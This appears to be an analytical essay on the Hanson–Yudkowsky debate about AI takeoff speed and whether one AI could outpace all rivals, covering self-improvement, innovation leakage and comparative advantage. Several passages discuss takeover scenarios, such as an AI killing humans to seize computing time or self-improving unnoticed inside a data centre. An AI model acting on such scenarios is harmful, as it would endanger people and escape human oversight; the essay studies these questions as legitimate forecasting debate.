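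The last step is to have the mind take over from natural selection and improve itself. Money from a bond that pays a fixed sum each year adds up linearly, but it grows exponentially if the payments are used to buy more bonds. Similarly, progress that is steady under an unchanging optimizer should accelerate once the optimizer itself improves. *Hard Takeoff* concludes that a self-improving AI will either stall or improve very rapidly, and that gradual improvement would require an improbably exact law of diminishing returns.

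A commenter objected that the equation for this kind of growth, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, allows both fast and slow growth, since *m* can take any value. An *m* of 0.14 a year doubles an AI's ability every five years, and an *m* of 50 doubles it every five days. Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could call a gradual path unlikely without being able to predict the speed. He answered that the speeds people would consider gradual are a narrow slice of all possible speeds, so an AI would probably miss them. The reply was that an AI must begin within that slice, because humans will do the early work of improving it and will go on making its parts. Humans have done both so far, which makes a gradual start much more likely than Yudkowsky's picture of a random speed suggests.

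### Visible flaws and accumulated content

In *What Core Argument?* Hanson granted that evolution is a poor designer and has probably left room for large improvements in the architecture, or basic design, of minds. But he argued that nobody had shown that many powerful improvements would be easy to find quickly, or that architecture matters more than content, the many particular things a mind has learned.

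The discussion below the post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, dealt mainly with the first doubt. Yudkowsky said that minds would eventually hit diminishing returns, but that there was nothing special about the human level. Human thinking had many visible flaws, he said, and an AI could surpass us just by correcting them. He thought scientists spent so much effort on red herrings and silly ideas that there was "at least three orders of magnitude speedup" to gain. Hanson replied that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

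Hanson's argument is stronger here. A thousandfold speedup would mean that a scientist who works 2,000 hours a year makes all the real progress in two of them. That may be true, but a red herring usually looks like a promising lead until somebody has followed it. A better mind would follow fewer, but Yudkowsky gave no reason to think it could avoid almost all of them.

Yudkowsky was equally firm about content and gave even less argument. The next day, in a list of his positions, he wrote that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and about being able to learn things rather than already knowing them. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on a lot of data, has since produced evidence for both his view and Hanson's. One general method of learning was enough for translation, programming and much else, without anyone typing in facts as Lenat's team did for Cyc. Yudkowsky later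 remarked that deep learning had generalized faster and earlier than in the view he had argued to Hanson. But the networks learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and some of the largest gains came with little change in design. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had nearly the same architecture as its predecessor and over a hundred times as many adjustable numbers.

### What evolution was selecting for

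Later critics questioned whether the human–chimpanzee gap is evidence about AI. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument from Hanson to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who took it up in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Christiano argued that evolution selected chimpanzees for living as chimpanzees, not for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them far better engineers could go unused for millions of years. Once such abilities became advantageous, hominids improved at them quickly. AI companies are always looking for useful abilities, so they are unlikely to leave such large gains unused.

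Christiano therefore expected the world to see merely very powerful AI before incredibly powerful AI. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that such statements are often true, but not in the way people imagine. An almost critical uranium pile did exist before the first critical one, he noted, but only an hour before. The reply is fair, but it doesn't address Christiano's explanation of the chimpanzees. A better answer is that AI companies also get abilities they didn't aim for. They trained early language models to predict text, and discovered afterwards what else the models could do.

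Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, started from a fact Yudkowsky had also noted, that what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Each generation leaves behind only a slight shift in the balance of inherited traits. Pope argued that humans pulled ahead because culture began to preserve what individuals had learned, and that AI developers can't make the same gain again because they already keep their data, code and trained models. In a 2024 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Hanson similarly credited human success more to culture than to the size of individual brains.

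A rough model shows how much culture could explain. Suppose that each generation of hominids invents one technique and passes on a fraction *f* of all the techniques it has. The number of techniques settles at 1 / (1 − *f*), the same formula as for the compiler. If the young learn 90% of what their elders know, the group ends up with ten techniques, and if they learn 99%, it ends up with a hundred. A modest improvement in memory or imitation has multiplied the group's culture by ten without making anybody more inventive. So Believer was right that a small change in a brain can bring a large jump in ability. But computers already copy files almost perfectly, so AI can't make this particular jump by getting better at copying.

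Recent biology fits this picture fairly well. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel et al., 2024) examined fossils from the last seven million years and found that brains grew gradually within each species, not in leaps from one species to the next. Chimpanzees also seem to have the beginnings of what culture needs. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen et al., 2024) gave two groups, 66 animals in all, a puzzle box that none of them opened in three months. After one chimpanzee in each group was taught to open it, fourteen others learned to do so. This makes the difference between chimpanzees and humans look more like one of degree, as in the model, than like a missing part.

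Yudkowsky had anticipated the argument from culture in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He doubted that chimpanzees would ever understand linear algebra, even if they could pass skills directly from brain to brain for a million years. He also doubted that humans had got most of the benefit from sharing knowledge. People have to compress what they know into words and spend years teaching it to their children, whereas AIs might hand complete skills to thousands of copies. This is a real advantage, and a system whose copies forget what they learn on each job has not yet gained all of it. But he recognised that the first small amount of sharing may be worth more than all later improvements. We therefore can't use the gap between chimpanzees and humans to estimate how much benefit is left to gain.

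### How sudden AI progress has been

AI now provides more direct evidence. The steady lengthening of the tasks that AI agents can complete looks more like what Hanson and Christiano expected than like a sudden jump. However, an average over many tasks can hide jumps in particular skills, and at least one has occurred. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its AI model Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

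Being seven months ahead of the old trend matters to anyone who has to defend a computer network, but it is small by the standards of the debate, because the old trend would have reached the same level by about November 2026. A discontinuity like the one Yudkowsky inferred from human evolution would put a system so far ahead that the old trend would be no use for predicting when others would catch up.

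There is still little evidence about his stronger prediction, which concerns what happens when AI does the research. AI now writes a large share of the code at the leading laboratories, but that share doesn't measure how much faster they make progress. If programming took 60% of a project's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the project would go only two and a half times as fast, because the other 40% would remain. Automating 90% of the work would make it ten times as fast. The speedup stays modest for a long time and then climbs steeply as AI takes over the last human tasks, so a modest speedup today is compatible with either man's forecast.

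Researchers who know this record well still disagree about what it implies for AI. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Erdil's 20% is far above Hanson's 2008 upper limit of 1%, but Hanson's figure was for a single AI taking over without warning, while Erdil's explosion could involve many companies and give plenty of warning.

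## Whether the first to jump leaves the others behind

Those who make a jump in ability need not leave the rest behind if the rest can trade with them or copy them. In *Surprised by Brains*, Skeptic expects trade to keep the chimpanzees from being left behind. The argument comes from Ricardo's 1817 account of comparative advantage, which showed that a country can gain by trading with another even if it is better than the other at making everything.

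Suppose that in a ten-hour day a hominid can make ten axes or gather ten baskets of nuts, while a chimpanzee can make one axe or gather five baskets. The hominid is better at both, but in the time each takes to make an axe, the hominid could gather only one basket and the chimpanzee five. Both therefore gain by trading at any rate between one and five baskets per axe. At two baskets per axe, the hominid spends two hours making two axes and receives four baskets, which would have taken four hours to gather. The chimpanzee spends eight hours gathering those baskets and receives two axes, which would have taken 20 hours to make.

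Skeptic applies this to ideas and concludes that hominids will trade them even with animals that think less well. Believer answers that the effort of explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will outweigh anything the chimpanzee can give back.

The hominid in the example saves two hours by trading. If it takes three hours to explain what is wanted and throw out the rotten nuts, the hominid does better gathering alone. A different exchange rate may not help either. A chimpanzee would give at most five baskets, a whole day's gathering, for an axe. That saves the hominid four hours, so if the explaining takes more than four hours a day, no exchange rate benefits both sides. Believer's answer is also stronger for ideas than for nuts, because a chimpanzee has to learn only once which nuts to bring, but every new idea needs a new explanation.

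### The exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The day before the dialogue appeared, Hanson (2008), in *Emulations Go Foom*, gave a different reason to expect followers to keep up. He imagined that companies would learn to scan a human brain and run a working copy of it on a computer. He thought dozens of groups would try once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, even with a 1% chance of success. After one group succeeded, so much money would pour in that the leader could hardly be much more than a year ahead. The first group to make a working copy might not be the first to sell one or to make one cheaply.

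Hanson attributed this to leakage, the spread of an innovation from its first holder to others. Life got far ahead of lifeless matter, and humans far ahead of other animals, mainly because innovations could hardly leak across those boundaries. The innovations of farmers and industrialists leaked much more, and their leads were much smaller. Carl Shulman, another participant in the debate, objected that people do keep secrets. The wartime atomic bomb project leaked to the Soviet Union, with which some of its scientists sympathized, but it kept its secrets from the Nazis rather better. Hanson replied that he had only said human projects leak a lot more than humans did to chimpanzees. That is true, but a project could leak that much more and still keep an important secret for a year.

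In the comments on the dialogue, Hanson applied the argument to Skeptic's chimpanzees. When early humans stumbled on improvements to the brain, chimpanzees had almost no way to get them, because useful genes rarely cross between species. The improvements could spread only as humans spread. People, however, can also get innovations from each other by imitating and talking. Different languages and standards hinder this, but innovations have still leaked enough to limit how much the first to have one gains over everyone else. Hanson asked what would stop this from continuing.

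Yudkowsky found the answer "entirely obvious". He expected the gains to come mainly from rewriting minds, and to a lesser extent from better hardware. Even if AIs traded such improvements, which he thought unlikely, a human couldn't install a better algorithm for the cortex or a set of faster neurons. Fitting them to a human brain would take technology so advanced that an AI could build a much better brain from scratch with the same effort. He added that people can now move genes between humans and chimpanzees, but only because humans are already so far ahead.

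Hanson said this was the key point he had been waiting for Yudkowsky to argue clearly. He asked why one AI's innovations would not soon spread to other AIs, and why an unfriendly AI would use those innovations to make war when it could trade.

Yudkowsky had explained why AIs as a group might outpace humans, but Hanson wanted to know why one AI should outpace all the others. If AIs shared every improvement, they would stay level with one another while humans, who couldn't install the improvements, fell behind. A reader of the thread noticed the mismatch and wondered why Hanson kept asking about many AIs when Yudkowsky had already said that he didn't expect several superintelligent ones to compete.

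### Humans among many AIs

Ten days later, in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky compared humans in an economy of AIs to a country that can't adopt new technology and where nobody can invest. He also returned to Ricardo's law, describing it as a theorem that unemployment should not exist. He thought unemployment exists partly because of taxes and regulations, but mainly because employers have to train people, supervise them and check their work. In his view, an AI that thought thousands of times faster than a person would not spend what felt like a year explaining something to get back a slow and probably wrong answer.

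For example, if the hominid becomes ten times faster at both jobs, making an axe still takes it as long as gathering one basket of nuts, and the chimpanzee still has a comparative advantage in gathering. But a day of the chimpanzee's work now saves the hominid at most twenty-four minutes instead of four hours, and explaining something to the chimpanzee still takes as long as the chimpanzee needs to understand it. Yudkowsky probably overstated how much this delay would matter for AI, because a computer can work on something else while it waits for a person to reply. Present-day AI systems explain things to enormous numbers of people at little cost.

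Even when trade continues, those left behind may not earn enough from it to live on. The United States had more than twenty million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960. Horses could still pull a plough, but after tractors spread, the work most horses could do was worth less than the cost of their feed.

A commenter on the dialogue raised a more serious objection, that the theory leaves out the option of killing the other party and taking its property. In the example, the hominid can trade for nuts or leave the chimpanzee alone, but can't take the trees. The commenter argued that leaving this option out is usually reasonable for humans, because a person's skills are often worth more than their possessions and killing destroys the skills. An AI might gain more from taking all the available computing time than from anything humans could sell it.

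Hanson thought self-interest would restrain the rich and powerful, as it always had, and pointed out that war was rare and becoming rarer. Shulman answered that the usual selfish reasons for sparing a weaker group, trading with it or taxing it, disappear once the group's labour is worth less than the cost of keeping it alive. He added that in Hanson's own scenario, humans could stay rich as owners only if whole populations of copied minds accepted deletion when they couldn't pay their rent. If owners could make copies that obedient, one owner or government could use a population of them to take over the world.

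So the number of AIs matters to humans too. Many AIs of similar strength would have some reason to uphold property law, since each would need protection from the rest, and humans might benefit from the same law, though this is far from certain. In the comments on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, one reader suggested that two unfriendly AIs, each able to kill humanity, would divide the Earth between them. The question is still open among researchers. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the debate that Patel published, Erdil and his opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, disagreed about how AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and about how much the good behaviour of current AIs tells us.

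### One AI among many

In the same December post, Yudkowsky explained why he expected one AI to pull ahead of the others. In 2008, every ambitious AI project had its own design, and nobody could buy ready-made knowledge for a new system. He thought that even two copies of the same program would have trouble sharing what they learned. If each formed its own concept of an apple and built further ideas on it, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. An AI would find it much easier to improve its own code than to adapt the improvement for an AI with a different design, so the gains would stay with the AI that made them. To get around this, AIs would have to understand AI theory, and Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to have started by then.

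Hanson expected the designs to converge. He argued that new technologies usually start out in many forms and then settle on one that later seems obvious, as cars did after a period when some ran on steam. He also argued that commercial developers have more reason than visionaries to follow standards and share their work.

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the matter in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Yudkowsky said that organisations willing to spend more money can keep secrets, and gave the US National Security Agency as an example. Hanson asked why companies didn't keep their secrets that way if it was so easy. He also pointed out that leaks run in both directions. A team may have thirty insights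 that its rivals lack, but if the rivals have thirty others, its overall lead may be small.

They did agree that if one project speeds up and everything else stays the same, it is more likely to get far ahead. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the leader doubles its ability every *T* months, and its rivals have no ideas of their own but get each of the leader's improvements *d* months late. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

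2^(*d*/*T*).

If improvements take six months to leak to rivals and ability doubles every two years, the leader is about 19% ahead. If ability instead doubles every month and the delay stays at six months, the leader is sixty-four times as able as its rivals. To keep the lead at 19%, improvements would have to leak in about a week. Hanson's argument therefore holds only if leaks get faster as progress does, or if rivals also make many improvements of their own.

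A few days after the debate, Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that to take over, a single AI would have to find powerful insights faster than all the other research teams who shared their results, and keep doing so until it could learn more in a few weeks than the rest of the world knew. He did not count running on silicon or being able to edit its own code as advantages, because every competing team's AI would have them too. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's 2008 comment, which explained only why humans would be left out.

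Yudkowsky had said at the debate that he thought of intelligence as a single machine, like a car, that somebody builds and that then works. Hanson thought it was more like the quality of New York, which comes from thousands of small things. Yudkowsky accepted that whether one project could leave the others behind depended entirely on which view was right. If intelligence comes in many small pieces and each project does only a small part of the world's thinking about AI, no project can set off a chain reaction by itself. But he didn't think human intelligence was like that, and he expected the first prototype that really worked to have a large advantage. He added that people with brains nobody could upgrade would be left behind even if no single AI pulled ahead.

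In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), Hanson thought that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations, and that each had spread its gains more equally than the one before. He called this a weak guide to the next such event, which is fair because the trend has only three points. In *Foom Update* (2022), he added that the best AI system was not much better than the second or third best. He considered this weak evidence too, because he thought AI with broader abilities than a human's was still a long way off. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system could change his mind.

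### Leaks between AI companies

In 2023 *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared the two men's predictions with what had happened since, and judged Hanson clearly right about sharing. Most leading systems had converged on one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it could help with speech, text and images. Developers also routinely reused parts of one trained network in another. Some readers disagreed, and one said that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch. Such retraining favours Yudkowsky's view that trained minds are hard to combine. But it gives little support to his view that improvements stay with whoever makes them, because a company that knows a rival's method can catch up by training a new model with it.

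AI methods have spread quickly between companies. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it the next year for the first of its GPT models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid most of the reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests, and published both the model and an account of how it was trained. Methods also spread when researchers change employers or when companies train their own models on the answers of a rival's model, and sometimes learning that something can be done is enough for others to do it.

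By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models among the most capable, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind. This is close to what Hanson predicted for competing projects.

However, these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use, and the leading companies have stronger ones that they haven't released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. If one company holds its models back for nine months and another for three, the first may look six months behind when the two are level. The public gaps could therefore overstate or understate the real ones. But secrecy also slows the leaks, because competitors can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. Meanwhile, the company that built the model can use it to help develop the next one.

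Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many people in AI now expect such feedback to speed up progress greatly. If it does, past leaks between companies may be a poor guide to what happens next. Most of those leaks took months and went through people who published papers, changed jobs or studied a rival's product. An AI that improved itself inside one company's data centres would not need to publish its work or move between companies, and it might make several improvements before a competitor had copied one. In the comments on the 2011 debate, a reader recalled that the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and argued that such a delay would be very long for AI.

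There are also reasons to think the record will apply. A trained model is a file, so a spy could copy all of its improvements at once, which no chimpanzee could do with a human brain. The leader would also need a lot of hardware, and would have to keep finding improvements faster than several rivals whose own AIs were doing the same work. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as clever as a human's, in which case a small team might have overtaken everyone unnoticed. The leading systems have needed huge data centres, which take years to build and are hard to hide. This makes a surprise from an unknown project much less likely, but it also limits how much leaks help the followers, because a rival who learns the method still needs the chips to use it.
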